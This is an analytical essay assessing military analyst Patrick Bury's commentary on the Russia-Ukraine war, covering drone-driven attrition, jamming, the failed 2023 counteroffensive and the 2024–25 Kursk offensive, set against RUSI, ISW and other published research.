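# Patrick Bury on drones and the military lessons of the Russia-Ukraine war

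## Who Patrick Bury is and how drones changed the front line

Patrick Bury is a Reader at the University of Bath, in England, who studies warfare and counter-terrorism. He was an infantry captain in the British Army and later an analyst for NATO. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has commented on the war for British, Irish and international media. The invasion began with Russian armoured columns advancing on Kyiv and other cities. By October 2026, when the US broadcaster NPR published Myre's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), the front was more than 700 miles long and had barely moved in four years. Small drones now cause most of the casualties there.

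### Bury's background and the kind of evidence he offers

Bury served in the air assault infantry, and in 2010 he published *Callsign Hades*, a memoir of his platoon's tour in Sangin, Afghanistan. After the army he worked for NATO and then for a private security firm. In 2016 he finished a doctorate at Exeter on the British Army Reserve, and he joined the University of Bath the next year. These details come from the university's profile of him, which also lists regular appearances on the BBC, Sky News, Al-Jazeera and RTÉ and lists him as available to journalists as a commentator on the war.

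His academic work is mostly about military organisation, including what holds units together, how armies supply themselves and how they change. His current research fellowship is on how counter-terrorism in Europe and North America has changed since 2001. The recent journal articles on his Bath profile are about gallantry medals, selective conscription, counter-terrorism and Russian sabotage, rather than drones or the fighting in Ukraine.

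Bury's writing about the fighting is short commentary. For example, *How Ukraine's Kursk offensive has put Putin and Russia on the back foot* (2024) dates from the second week of Ukraine's attack on the Russian region of Kursk. It first appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. RTÉ republished it, and the same article ran in Novaya Gazeta Europe as *Putting Putin on the back foot* (2024) and in the Irish Examiner as *Kursk offensive has taken the war into Russia*. It relies on a published map, officials' statements, news reports and Bury's judgement as a former infantry officer. He reports no interviews or visits to the front.

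That is a reasonable basis for explaining what an army is trying to do, but a weak one for saying how often a drone hits or what stops it. Fieldwork such as Jack Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) is a better source for those questions. Watling, of the London defence think tank RUSI, interviewed and watched Ukrainian brigades, drone regiments and assault units, mostly in 2025.

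### How a drone-assisted strike works

Bury writes that on the main front, Russia had built up constant intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), largely with drones, and paired it with guided missiles and bombs. Ukrainian troops could hardly move without becoming targets, which made it difficult to mass forces for a breakthrough.

1. A reconnaissance drone finds a target. It circles over the enemy's side and streams video to its crew. Other sensors help the crew decide where to look: Watling describes Ukrainian units tracking Russian radio emissions and plotting repeated sightings on a heat map.
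2. The crew passes on the position. Ukrainian units do this through Delta, software that puts drone video, sensor readings and weapons on one live picture. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (2026) credits this joining-up of data with more of Ukraine's success than AI, which mostly does narrow jobs such as tracking an object in a video feed.
3. A commander picks a weapon. FPV drones, which a pilot flies into the target through the drone's own camera, suit moving vehicles and single soldiers. Against a lightly protected gun position, eight to ten artillery shells will also do. Drones usually carry too little explosive for a well-fortified position, so Watling's interviewees prefer laser-guided shells there, and the Russians also use glide bombs dropped from aircraft.
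4. The weapon flies to the target. An FPV pilot needs an almost instant picture the whole way. A two-second delay hardly troubles someone driving a ground robot, but it will probably crash an FPV.
5. A drone overhead films the result. If the target is still moving, the commander can order another strike.

The last step matters because many hits only damage the gun, which the Russians then recover and repair. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones destroy about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest.

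### Where jamming breaks the chain

Most of these steps depend on radio. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver is listening to, and if the noise arrives stronger than the signal, the link fails. If a reconnaissance drone loses its link, the crew loses its view. The pilot of an FPV drone can lose control seconds before impact. Jamming satellite navigation sends some guided weapons off course, and jamming the troops' own communications delays good sightings or keeps them from reaching the gunners. Bury partly credits Ukraine's early advance in Kursk to the jamming of Russian reconnaissance drones.

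Jamming also hurts the side that uses it. Watling found that units had to agree on frequencies and timings down to platoon level, or they would knock out their own drones and radios. During an assault under heavy jamming, unguided artillery becomes more valuable because its shells don't depend on a signal.

Drones can get round jamming in several ways. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that jamming doesn't affect, although the enemy can still find and kill the pilot. Some drones can lock on to a target's image and steer themselves for the last stretch. Ukrainian operators were unenthusiastic about this in 2025, and one weapons officer told Watling that pilots would avoid it whenever they could keep their video, because it was much less effective against most targets. In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a London School of Economics study of Ukrainian drone training, Matlack and Gill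 (2026) estimate that a system built today will be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months.

Bad weather can also make drones less effective. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked under fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. The daily count of Russian soldiers hit by Ukraine's drone forces fell by more than a third, from 688 to 437, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. Other conditions changed too, so a single day's figures cannot show how much of the drop was due to fog.

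### Output, casualties and the depth of the zone

The production figures come from Ukraine or its supporters, and they differ. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that President Zelensky put output at 10 million drones a year in July 2026, with a target of 20 million. Matlack and Gill had expected seven million for the whole of 2026. It is clearer that output is growing, since the defence ministry said in October that drone deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, overstates this a little, because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270% and the ministry was counting deliveries, not production. Russia is working at a similar scale, at least in people. Matlack and Gill cite a Russian effort to train 1.5 million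 drone operators by 2030.

Ukraine's defence ministry said on 27 October 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, also cites the Ukrainian General Staff's September figures of 46,230 Russian casualties, 32,739 of them (about 71%) from drones. The French Institute of International Relations estimated that the drone share of casualties rose from under 10% in 2022 to around 80% in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The 80% and 71% figures come from different organisations, so the gap between them is not evidence that drones are becoming less deadly.

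Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a higher figure in September 2026, saying that drones accounted for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But a strike may hurt nobody, so the figure is weak evidence of the share of casualties caused by drones.

The ministry says that it has video of every drone hit in its total and that Brave1, a state defence-technology body, verifies each one. This makes it harder to invent hits, but units earn points for verified hits and spend them on more drones and equipment, so they have an incentive to overclaim. Videos also often don't show how badly someone is hurt. The finding that drones cause most casualties looks solid, but the exact percentages don't.

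Estimates of the "kill zone", the belt in which anything that moves is likely to come under attack, vary even more:

- The Institute for the Study of War (2026), in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, put it at 15–25 km from the front line in May 2026. The institute is a US think tank that maps the fighting.
- A Ukrainian military spokesman, Viktor Trehubov, said 20 km in September 2026, in remarks that Rushton reported.
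- Myre gave 10 to 20 miles (16–32 km) in October 2026.
- Watling described a Ukrainian "attrition belt" of about 30 km in October 2025.
- The anthropologist Taras Fedirko (2026), in *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, wrote of a zone 40 km deep.

Some of this spread probably comes from where people start measuring. A belt reaching 20 km out from the line on each side is 40 km across. Danger also varies greatly within the belt. In the Ukrainian data for 2025 that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills happened within 3 km of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side.

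### An illustration: a column crossing the zone

A column of vehicles crossing 30 km of watched ground at 20 km/h would take 90 minutes. This example is invented, but the distance is in line with the estimates above.

The number of strikes also depends on the time from detection to strike. That time varies with the weapon, the distance and who is free to fire, so the values here are also assumptions. A team that needs 30 minutes to go from a sighting to a hit can complete three strikes before the column is across, and a team that needs ten minutes can complete nine. The column would have to cover the 30 km at 180 km/h to outrun even the first ten-minute strike. Several teams can work at once, which multiplies the total.

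Some indirect evidence suggests that the real times are closer to minutes than to hours. Watling reports that Ukrainian gun crews rarely fire more than about ten rounds in one mission before a drone is watching them. A howitzer can fire ten rounds in a few minutes, though that covers only the time taken to find the guns, not the rest of the process.

The calculation overstates the danger of the crossing. Most FPV kills happen in the inner 6 km, which the column would cross in 18 minutes. Many drones miss or lose their signal, and Watling found that a tank with suitable extra armour could take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable.

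The bigger problem is gathering the vehicles. If ten of them reach an assembly point inside the zone at ten-minute intervals, to avoid bunching on the road, the first must sit still for 90 minutes until the last arrives. Ukrainian forces use such delays to lay mines along the route they expect the attackers to take.

Watling argues that defenders can counter a larger attacking group by concentrating their own fire, even though drone operators see far more targets than they can hit. Drones and artillery in neighbouring sectors can join in, and the defenders can choose which vehicles to hit first. Losing the vehicle that clears mines may stop all the others.

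Both armies have adapted to drones. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 km of the entire front in the first 24 days of August 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian infantry now often advance on foot in groups of one to three, hiding from drones and trying to gather behind Ukrainian positions.

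### Attrition and manoeuvre

Attrition means wearing the enemy down by destroying soldiers and equipment faster than they can be replaced. Manoeuvre means moving forces into an advantageous position, such as behind the enemy's lines, so that the defence collapses without a fight for every trench. Constant surveillance favours attrition because manoeuvre needs surprise and concentrated forces, and drones make both very hard to achieve. Manoeuvre also needs supplies. Even when an attack breaks into the defences, the defender can hit the trucks bringing up fuel and ammunition, which slows the advance and gives the defender time to form a new line.

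The results are consistent with attrition. Re: Russia, an analysis site, estimates that Russia gained no more than 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, with over 400,000 killed and wounded. Ukraine aims to inflict about 50,000 Russian casualties a month. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that Russian losses had exceeded recruitment every month since December 2025, and Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reported that October 2026 was Russia's costliest month of the war.

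It is less clear how much of this is due to drones. Bury's article also mentions Russia's strong defences and the ratio of forces on the main front. Fedirko goes further and argues that Ukraine turned to drones because it was short of shells and soldiers, so they are as much a symptom of scarcity as a new way of war. Watling partly agrees. Ukraine relied on drones as Western supplies faltered and recruitment fell short, and the resulting thinly held line lets small Russian groups slip through. If so, a better-manned army might not face quite the same stalemate.

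Watling also dislikes the contrast between attrition and manoeuvre, because he thinks all warfare is attritional and the useful question is how to make the enemy lose more. The best Ukrainian assault units he observed use both. They send in armour and infantry only after spending days hunting the drones, pilots and guns that cover a small sector and cutting its supply routes. They attack under jamming and preferably in bad weather. Officers put losses at 5–10% when this works, against up to 50% in failed assaults that skip the preparation, though these figures come from only two commanders.

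By spring 2026, attacks with armoured vehicles were becoming more common again. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in March Ukrainian vehicles got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions in one southern sector. In May, the institute still judged that neither army could manoeuvre on a larger scale than these local attacks.

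## The first year of the war and the 2023 counteroffensive

On 22 February 2023, two days before the first anniversary of the invasion, Bury contributed a short piece to the University of Bath's *Reflections on Ukraine War* (2023). He wrote that the most important lesson so far was probably that "the will to fight and cohesion is paramount", despite all the technology in use. Cohesion, one of his academic subjects, is roughly how well soldiers stick together and work as a unit under fire. He did not mention drones. He credited HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher, with turning the fighting in Ukraine's favour.

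### From Kyiv to Bakhmut

Bury begins with Russia's attempt to quickly seize Kyiv and remove the government. He writes that Ukraine could trade space for time. Its forces gave up ground, let Russian formations drive past and then attacked the supplies behind them. Ukraine's will to resist gave Western help time to arrive, and this first stage of the war was over by April 2022.

Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, put more weight on troop numbers. Russia sent too few troops for a real war on several fronts because it expected its special services to disorganise the Ukrainian state. They also explain the deep Russian advance in the north partly by Ukraine having few forces there. Some of the space that Ukraine "traded" was therefore probably ground it couldn't have held anyway. Bury's main point still largely holds, because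 the Russian plan assumed hardly any organised resistance, and Ukrainian resistance was one reason it failed.

Russia then turned to a slower campaign in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, that relied on massed artillery. Bury thought this was working very well by the summer. In his account, HIMARS changed that because its rockets could reach Russian ammunition dumps, and the Russians then had to fire their guns less.

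Watling and colleagues agree that strikes on Russian supplies in June and July 2022 took away Russia's artillery advantage, but they list this alongside the heavy losses its best units had already suffered. *How the Battle for the Donbas Shaped Ukraine's Success* (2022), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, gives Russian losses more weight. It attributes Ukraine's later gains at Kharkiv and Kherson largely to the losses Ukraine inflicted in Donbas that spring and early summer. On this view, attrition made manoeuvre possible, and Bury gives the rockets a bit too much credit.

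Bury took the Kharkiv offensive of September 2022 as proof that Ukraine, with US intelligence support, could mount successful offensives. He thought the Kherson campaign showed the same, less spectacularly. But the two campaigns were quite different, and the 2023 offensive would look much more like Kherson. Russia had left Kharkiv thinly held by moving troops south to protect Kherson, and the timing of the Ukrainian attack at Kharkiv surprised the Russians. At Kherson they expected the attack and had prepared three defence lines. The Ukrainian assault slowed as losses mounted, and Russia eventually withdrew in good order because Ukrainian fire threatened its supply routes across the Dnipro River.

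By the time Bury wrote, Russia was sending infantry, often newly mobilised and badly trained, against the eastern city of Bakhmut. He saw this as a way to make up for lost armour and a lower rate of artillery fire. Ukraine's task was to hold on and inflict heavy casualties.

The casualty figures seem to support him. According to Watling and colleagues, 19,547 fighters of the Wagner Group, the private army that led the assault, were killed at Bakhmut and a similar number seriously wounded. About 10,000 Ukrainians were killed or severely wounded, a ratio of roughly four to one. But 88% of Wagner's losses were convicts, whom Russia considered disposable, while Ukraine was losing experienced soldiers. In February, the month of Bury's assessment, Russian artillery also gained control of the main roads into the city, and the balance of losses turned against Ukraine. Watling and colleagues think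 Ukraine should have withdrawn then on military grounds, but its government feared that bad news from the front would slow Western deliveries of tanks and ammunition.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the assault groups that later spread across the Russian army to Wagner's methods at Bakhmut.

### What Bury expected next

Bury's hunch was that the attacks ordered by Russia's new commander, General Gerasimov, were the expected spring offensive itself and not a prelude to something bigger. He seems to have been right. His other forecasts came with conditions:

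- Ukraine would have "a decent chance of punching through Russian lines" in the summer if it could protect, sustain and use its forces correctly. It should commit as few reserves as possible to the defence until then. He suggested an attack in the east around Kreminna and Svatove, one in the south towards Melitopol, or the first followed by the second.
- At least another six to eight months of heavy fighting lay ahead. Talks might become possible after the summer, but both sides would have to want them.
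- If Putin faced major defeat, Bury expected him to escalate "up the nuclear ladder" to try to freeze the conflict.

The forecast about the war's length was correct but easy to meet, because "at least" only sets a minimum. Russia and Ukraine were still fighting more than three years later. The possible opening for talks did not lead to a settlement. RUSI's *Four Years On* quotes the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, conceding in December 2025 that Washington could not "force" a peace deal.

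The nuclear forecast is still untested, since the 2023 offensive never brought Russia close to a major defeat. It is also vague, as a nuclear "ladder" has many rungs below actual use, such as threats. Ukraine tested the remaining forecast, of a breakthrough, in June 2023.

### The plan and what happened to it

Ukraine wanted to cut the strip of occupied land that connects Russia to Crimea. In the original plan, 12 armoured and mechanised brigades would break through on a 30 km front, isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days and then drive south to Melitopol. The attack had to be fast so that Ukraine would need to beat only six Russian regiments, or about 30% of the 105,000 troops available to defend the route, before Russia could bring up the rest.

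Ukraine never reached Tokmak, and Watling and colleagues conclude that the offensive achieved none of its objectives. They interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and commanders throughout 2023 and had access to unusually detailed data. They wrote the study with the Ukrainian General Staff, relied mostly on its figures, and say that their analysis is not impartial.

Minefields did much of the early damage. Russian engineers had deepened them from the 120 metres in their doctrine to as much as 500 metres, according to RUSI's *Stormbreak* (2023). A typical failed breach went like this:

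1. Ukrainian crews fired a line of explosives across the minefield to blast a lane through it. The lane often ended before the mines did.
2. A company of armoured vehicles entered the lane. Usually only the first vehicle had mine-clearing equipment, and inexperienced drivers behind it sometimes strayed off the path.
3. Russian missile teams or mines stopped the first vehicle.
4. The others could not turn round or drive past without hitting mines themselves.
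5. Russian artillery shelled the stuck column.

The corps that led the attack had just ten demining vehicles, and these overheated if they ploughed for too long. Once most of them were gone, soldiers had to clear more of the mines by hand. Infantry from more experienced brigades took some positions on foot, but slowly, which gave Russia the time the plan was supposed to deny it.

The balance of forces had also changed since Kharkiv. According to Ukrainian data, the Russian force in Ukraine grew from about 200,000 troops in autumn 2022 to 420,000 by June 2023. Over the same period, its tanks increased from about 930 to 1,980 and its artillery pieces from 1,350 to 2,750. On the main axis, Ukraine never had more than 55 guns of 155 mm, the standard Western calibre, in action at once. Each fired about 70 rounds a day at best, and at times Ukrainian guns had as few as ten. Bury had expected Western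 tanks to lead the attack, but Ukraine had received only 150 Western-designed tanks by mid-2024.

Recruits also had little training, typically five weeks in Britain and perhaps another month with their units. Watling and colleagues think preparing a force for such an attack takes about eight months. The lack of training showed on the first night. The new brigades had not coordinated properly with the troops already holding the line, and friendly fire and Ukraine's own obstacles delayed them. They attacked in daylight, about three hours after the opening bombardment.

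The rockets that had helped Ukraine so much in 2022 made less difference in 2023. Russian jamming could send whole salvos off course, Russian crews had adjusted their air defences to shoot the rockets down, and Ukraine had only about seven a day for the entire front. Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, had been about 70% effective early in the war, but by August 2023 it was hitting its aiming point 6% of the time.

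### Was there a decent chance?

Ukraine did badly on all of Bury's conditions. It could not protect its breaching vehicles or keep its assault units supplied. It led the main attack with new troops while many experienced ones held other sectors. It had, in a sense, followed his advice about reserves by keeping the new brigades out of Bakhmut, but the veterans who died there could have strengthened those brigades.

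The offensive's failure doesn't contradict the forecast, which depended on Ukraine using its forces "correctly". But that condition is loose, because almost any failed offensive can be blamed on incorrect use of forces. It is harder to tell whether the attack could have worked if Ukraine had met the forecast's conditions.

Watling and colleagues think a breakthrough to Tokmak was possible with the planned concentration and speed. The fighting from July gives this view a little support. Ukraine committed its last fresh corps, narrowed the attack from 30 km to 10 km, and began to win small fights. In one, 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians from a position. But the advance stayed very slow and ran into a corridor 7 km wide, with Russian fire from high ground on both sides.

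Other analysts put more weight on the strength of the defence. *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared rates of advance in offensives from the First World War to 2023 and concluded that defenders had the advantage in this war. The Russians also knew where the attack would come and roughly when. Bury had written that the Ukrainians were "great at surprises", but leaked US documents, Ukrainian publicity and the small number of well-equipped brigades made surprise very unlikely. A "decent chance" therefore looks too optimistic for the force that attacked in June, though it is hard to say whether it was too optimistic for the 12-brigade force in the original plan.

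### Helicopters and drones

In his August 2024 article on the Kursk offensive, Bury wrote that Russian attack helicopters had been "crucial in breaking up" the 2023 attack. Russia had about 60 combat helicopters available in the sector. The helicopters and tanks on hilltops fired guided missiles at Ukrainian supply routes, which FPV drones also attacked.

Watling and colleagues' description of the first failed breaches, however, mentions mines, artillery, and missiles fired by infantry and tanks, but not helicopters. This is only weak evidence against Bury, because they chose to leave most discussion of airpower out of their study. Press reports from June 2023 did describe helicopters as a problem for Ukrainian armour. Helicopters clearly mattered, but vehicles already stopped by mines are much easier targets, so "crucial" is probably too strong if it means that helicopters mattered more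 than the minefields.

The clearest effect of drones was on artillery. The Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target, was such a threat to Ukrainian guns that crews could not move them forward behind the infantry. As the infantry advanced, they came within range of more Russian guns, and fewer Ukrainian guns could fire back. Constant Russian surveillance also made it dangerous to bring up supplies. There were only a few narrow lanes through the mines, and units short of night-vision equipment often had to use these lanes by day.

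Still, Watling and colleagues blame the failure mainly on a plan for which Ukraine and its partners had not provided enough trained troops and equipment. Drones greatly increased the losses from a slow attack, but it was slow from the start for other reasons.

### Will and cohesion after the counteroffensive

The offensive gives mixed support to Bury's main lesson. The will to fight may well be decisive, but an attacker can't plan on the enemy losing it. When Ukrainian planners realised that they could not carry out the original plan, they hoped instead that the shock of the first assault would break Russian morale, as it had at Kharkiv. Some Russian soldiers were nervous about facing NATO equipment, but their confidence recovered as videos of wrecked Ukrainian vehicles spread among them. Watling and colleagues consider this reliance on a Russian collapse the most serious error in Ukraine's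 planning, and compare it with Russia's own mistake in 2022.

Lack of cohesion is a better explanation. The new brigades had hardly trained as brigades, and commanders short of equipment sometimes drew on three of them to support a single company attack. Units that did not know each other fired on each other. Ukrainian soldiers lacked cohesion but were highly motivated, a distinction Bury's assessment does not make. Cohesion also took time and equipment to build, and Ukraine's partners had spent months deciding what to send.

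### When drones entered Bury's explanation

Drones were already common when Bury left them out. In *Meatgrinder*, a RUSI report of May 2023, Watling and Reynolds wrote that Ukrainian drone losses "remain" at about 10,000 a month, so the rate was not new. Russia had roughly one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, aimed mainly at drones. The omission is easier to understand because drones caused a much smaller share of casualties in 2022 than they do now. Artillery, which Bury did write about, killed far more people.

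By August 2024, Bury was citing drone surveillance as one of the main reasons Ukraine could not mass forces on the main front. His published explanations therefore changed at some point in the 18 months after the Bath assessment. His broadcasts do little to narrow this down. The first episode with drones in its title in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of patrick bury* is an RTÉ radio discussion from June 2025, ten months after the Kursk article. Even in that article, he used drones to explain the stalemate of 2024, but wrote about helicopters and leaked plans when he looked back at the failure of 2023.

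## The Kursk offensive of August 2024

On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed the border into the Russian region of Kursk and drove towards the town of Sudzha. The attack surprised almost everyone, including Bury, who admits he had not thought Ukraine had the soldiers and equipment to spare. He counts elements of six brigades in the attack. Within about a week, the troops had advanced up to 30 km and held an area of about 800 square kilometres, some 40 km wide. Bury calls this the greatest loss of western Russian territory since April 1944.

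### Bury's explanation

Bury writes that Russian surveillance and strikes had made a breakthrough on the main front very difficult, and that Ukraine avoided them by attacking elsewhere. Ukraine kept the plan secret, unlike in 2023, and picked a weakly defended stretch of border nearly 200 km from the closest fighting and 350 km from the main front. Bury thinks the choice of location was perhaps the most important part of the plan.

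Once across the border, reconnaissance groups went ahead of the main columns and spread confusion. Air defences and jammers moved up with the columns and formed what Bury calls a "bubble" over them. The air defences made it dangerous for Russian jets and helicopters to come close, and the jammers blocked the frequencies Russian reconnaissance drones needed. Under this cover, the mechanised brigades got behind Russian positions and fanned out, while Ukrainian jets hit ground targets. Bury credits the combination of these arms, of which drones are only one part.

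### How secret the attack was and how weak the border was

Drones are good at finding vehicles, but they can't show what a commander plans to do with them. Ukraine hid its purpose better than its troops. Bury mentions reports that Russian soldiers on the border had tried to warn of a build-up. According to Evans's (2025) study for the Institute for the Study of War, *Ukraine’s Kursk Incursion*, Russian authorities had reportedly known of the threat for months. But Kyiv had been warning publicly that Russia was about to attack the neighbouring Ukrainian region of Sumy. This let Ukraine pass off the arriving troops as defenders, as the Kyiv Independent's *The rise and fall of Ukraine's Kursk gambit* explains.

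The border defence was weak mainly in quality rather than numbers. Evans puts the initial Ukrainian force at up to 11,000 and cites a Ukrainian estimate of about 11,000 Russians in the region, so Ukraine may not have outnumbered them. The Russians were largely conscripts, border guards and internal security troops, with few fortifications. This fits Bury's emphasis on where Ukraine attacked.

### Jamming that protects an advance

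Russian military bloggers described a pattern that the Ukrainians repeated as they advanced. They flew drones to find the Russian positions, then brought jammers forward to block Russian drones and radios. FPV drones struck the positions, and small armoured groups seized and held them, with drones overhead, until more troops arrived. Evans relies on the bloggers for this account, and one of them had a reason to stress how well the jamming worked, because he was using the episode to demand drones that could resist it.

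A jammer only affects the frequencies it covers, so the attacker needs to know which ones the enemy's drones use. Watling found that Ukrainian units learn this by listening to Russian transmissions. They can also intercept the video from some Russian drones, which shows them what the Russians are targeting. Most Ukrainian jammers are now small antennas that can run off a vehicle's power, which makes them easier to bring on an attack.

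Jamming does not stop a drone that uses an unexpected frequency. In Kursk, Russia changed the frequencies of its attack drones and later turned to fibre-optic drones.

Bury also reported that Ukrainian FPV drones had hit helicopters for the first time. He thought this could greatly reduce Russia's ability to use helicopters near the front. A year later, Watling found that Ukrainian units preferred shoulder-fired missiles against helicopters and used FPVs to bring down slow reconnaissance drones. The FPV threat may still have made helicopter crews more cautious.

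### Bury's forecast and the Russian counterattack

Bury expected Russia's numerical advantage to eventually force Ukraine to withdraw or dig in on Russian soil nearer the border, unless there was another Ukrainian surprise, a Russian military disaster or a political deal. He thought any withdrawal should come early, because it is hard to retreat while in contact with the enemy. If Ukraine tried to hold the whole captured area, it would have to keep reinforcing and supplying it, and would risk being "badly mauled".

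Russia built up a large advantage in troops. It had 30,000 to 45,000 in the region by mid-September 2024 and about 78,000, including 11,000 North Koreans, by January 2025. Ukraine had at most 30,000. This advantage alone brought only slow gains. During the autumn, Russian armoured attacks failed to cut the captured area in two, and Russia resorted to high-casualty infantry assaults. By 5 February, six months after Ukraine's invasion, Russia had retaken at least 57% of the area, or about 655 square kilometres.

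### Fibre-optic drones on the supply road

Ukraine supplied its troops in Kursk mostly along one paved road, from the city of Sumy to Sudzha. From September, Russia concentrated on the flanks of the captured area and pushed them inwards, which brought its drone crews closer to the road. Most of the officers who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda for *What happened in Russia's Kursk Oblast during the last month of defence* (2025) thought their command had made this easier by putting weaker units on the flanks and the best brigades in the centre.

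Width matters so much because it determines how far enemy drones must fly to reach a road. In a hypothetical area 40 km wide, a road down the middle is 20 km from the enemy on either side. If the area narrows to 20 km, that distance falls to 10 km, and many more drones can reach the road.

In early January 2025, Russia began flying large numbers of fibre-optic drones over it. These drones receive their commands as light through a cable, so the electronic part of the "bubble" was useless against them. The cable makes a drone heavier and less agile and limits its range, but by then the Russians were close enough to use them. Baltic Sentinel's *Trump's Intelligence Cut Gave A Significant Momentum For Russian Troops in Kursk* identifies the crews as Rubicon, a specialist Russian drone unit, and says they also used ordinary FPVs.

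Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that their units last drove pickup trucks into Kursk in late January or early February. After that, soldiers left their vehicles in a Ukrainian village and walked 10 to 15 km to their positions, which took a day or two. One described carrying ammunition, water and three days' food for 12 km and hiding from drones every 30 to 40 minutes. Ukraine could no longer bring up reinforcements quickly when the Russians attacked, and from mid-February it could hardly recover damaged vehicles.

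In February the Ukrainian air force destroyed a Russian strongpoint from which crews were launching drones, and a signaller thought Ukraine should have done this more often. Ukraine also hung netting over part of the road, but did so late. Fibre-optic drones have since become more expensive. By May 2026, the price of a 50 km spool of cable had risen from about $300 to $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). An ordinary FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

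### The withdrawal

Ukraine still held about 350 square kilometres in early March 2025. Within days, Russian troops broke through south of Sudzha and advanced 5 km towards the last field tracks out of the region. Others crawled through a disused gas pipeline and came out behind Ukrainian positions on 8 March. The Ukrainians had known about the pipeline plan for five days but had to divert the troops meant to counter it to the breakthrough. Russia also destroyed four bridges around Sudzha, which trapped heavy vehicles on the wrong side of the rivers.

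Ukrainian troops had left Sudzha by about 13 March. A week later Ukraine held only about 100 square kilometres.

Russian fire already controlled the supply road before the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine that month, as OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, points out. The pause, which some people blamed for the collapse, probably made things worse but wasn't the main cause.

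Accounts of the retreat differ. Ruslan Leviev, a Russian opposition activist who runs an independent group that tracks the fighting, told DW that Ukraine was withdrawing in an orderly way. An artillery platoon commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit spent a week in chaos waiting for permission to leave, then left without it. He said many units walked 15 to 20 km to get out. I would put more weight on the soldiers' version because several others described something similar, though soldiers can't see the whole battle.

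Most of the evidence supports Bury's advice to leave early. Jakub Janovsky of Oryx, a project that counts equipment losses from photographs and videos, told the Kyiv Independent that staying was no longer viable from around early February. Over the whole battle, Ukraine lost an estimated 790 pieces of equipment and Russia 740. From late February to mid-March, Ukraine lost 122 and Russia 51. If the two counts are comparable, Ukraine had lost slightly less than Russia before those last weeks.

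Ukraine had some reason to stay in Kursk through the autumn. Ukrainska Pravda notes that if Ukraine had left earlier, it would not have put around 20,000 Russians out of action there. Evans adds that the operation tied down parts of Russia's elite airborne and marine units and reportedly prevented an attack on Sumy. But it also occupied experienced Ukrainian brigades, and Russia kept advancing in Donetsk, so Bury had been right to doubt that the offensive would relieve the defenders there. Leaving in January would have kept most of the benefits and avoided the worst of the retreat.

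Bury guessed that Ukraine ultimately wanted land to trade in negotiations. Ukraine lost most of that land before it could trade it. He had written that the operation's importance would depend on its outcome, but he does not seem to have published a later judgement on Kursk.

### Did Kursk show that manoeuvre is still possible?

Evans thinks Kursk showed that surprise and rapid movement are possible "under the right conditions", and that the war is not permanently stalemated. Evans suggests that Ukraine could concentrate jammers on a chosen part of the main front and try something similar there, but concedes that even the weakest parts of that front are probably much better fortified and manned than the Kursk border was.

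Halem, in *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare?*, calls Kursk the only major operational manoeuvre of the war since November 2022. Like Watling, he attributes the rarity of such manoeuvres partly to surveillance by drones, which cover the ground to a depth of 30 to 50 km, and by satellites, which cover the area beyond. The United States won fast victories between 1991 and 2003 with a network of sensors and precision weapons. Its enemies had nothing comparable, whereas both sides in Ukraine have such a network.

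In August 2024 Russia had such a network on the main front but not around Sudzha, which helps to explain why Ukraine fought in Kursk with an advantage like the American one for a few weeks. The advantage disappeared once Russia had brought in enough troops and drones.

Ukraine attacked again north-east of Sudzha on 5 and 6 January 2025 but failed to take and hold ground. Russian forces were still struggling with Ukrainian jamming at the time, so jamming alone was not enough against a properly manned defence. Russia's own armoured attacks had also failed, despite its larger numbers. Nick Reynolds, quoted in RUSI's *Ukrainian drone tactics make their way to Kursk region* (2024), had doubted from the start that drones and jamming explained much of the August success. He also wondered whether Ukraine could repeat it without equally meticulous planning.

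The Kursk offensive is good evidence that an army can still move fast through a thin defence, but it does little to show that an army can break through a strong one.

### Making a weak point instead of finding one

The method that Watling describes is more relevant to the main front, because the attackers create the weak point themselves. He pieced it together from several Ukrainian officers' accounts, and it is not official doctrine. It has roughly seven phases:

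1. Survey: the attackers shoot down Russian reconnaissance drones, then send their own to find the guns, drone pilots, jammers and supply routes that support the sector.
2. Isolate: artillery and drones hit those targets, and bomber drones mine the roads. Some supplies can still get through, as long as delivering them costs the Russians at least as much as they gain.
3. Degrade: drones strike command posts, ammunition and fighting positions inside the sector.
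4. Fix: FPVs stay overhead, many of them without a target, so that the defenders can't safely move and the attackers' information stays accurate.
5. Suppress: ground robots with guns fire from one side while artillery and jamming intensify. The assault usually starts when the ground and the objects on it are at similar temperatures, which makes thermal cameras less useful.
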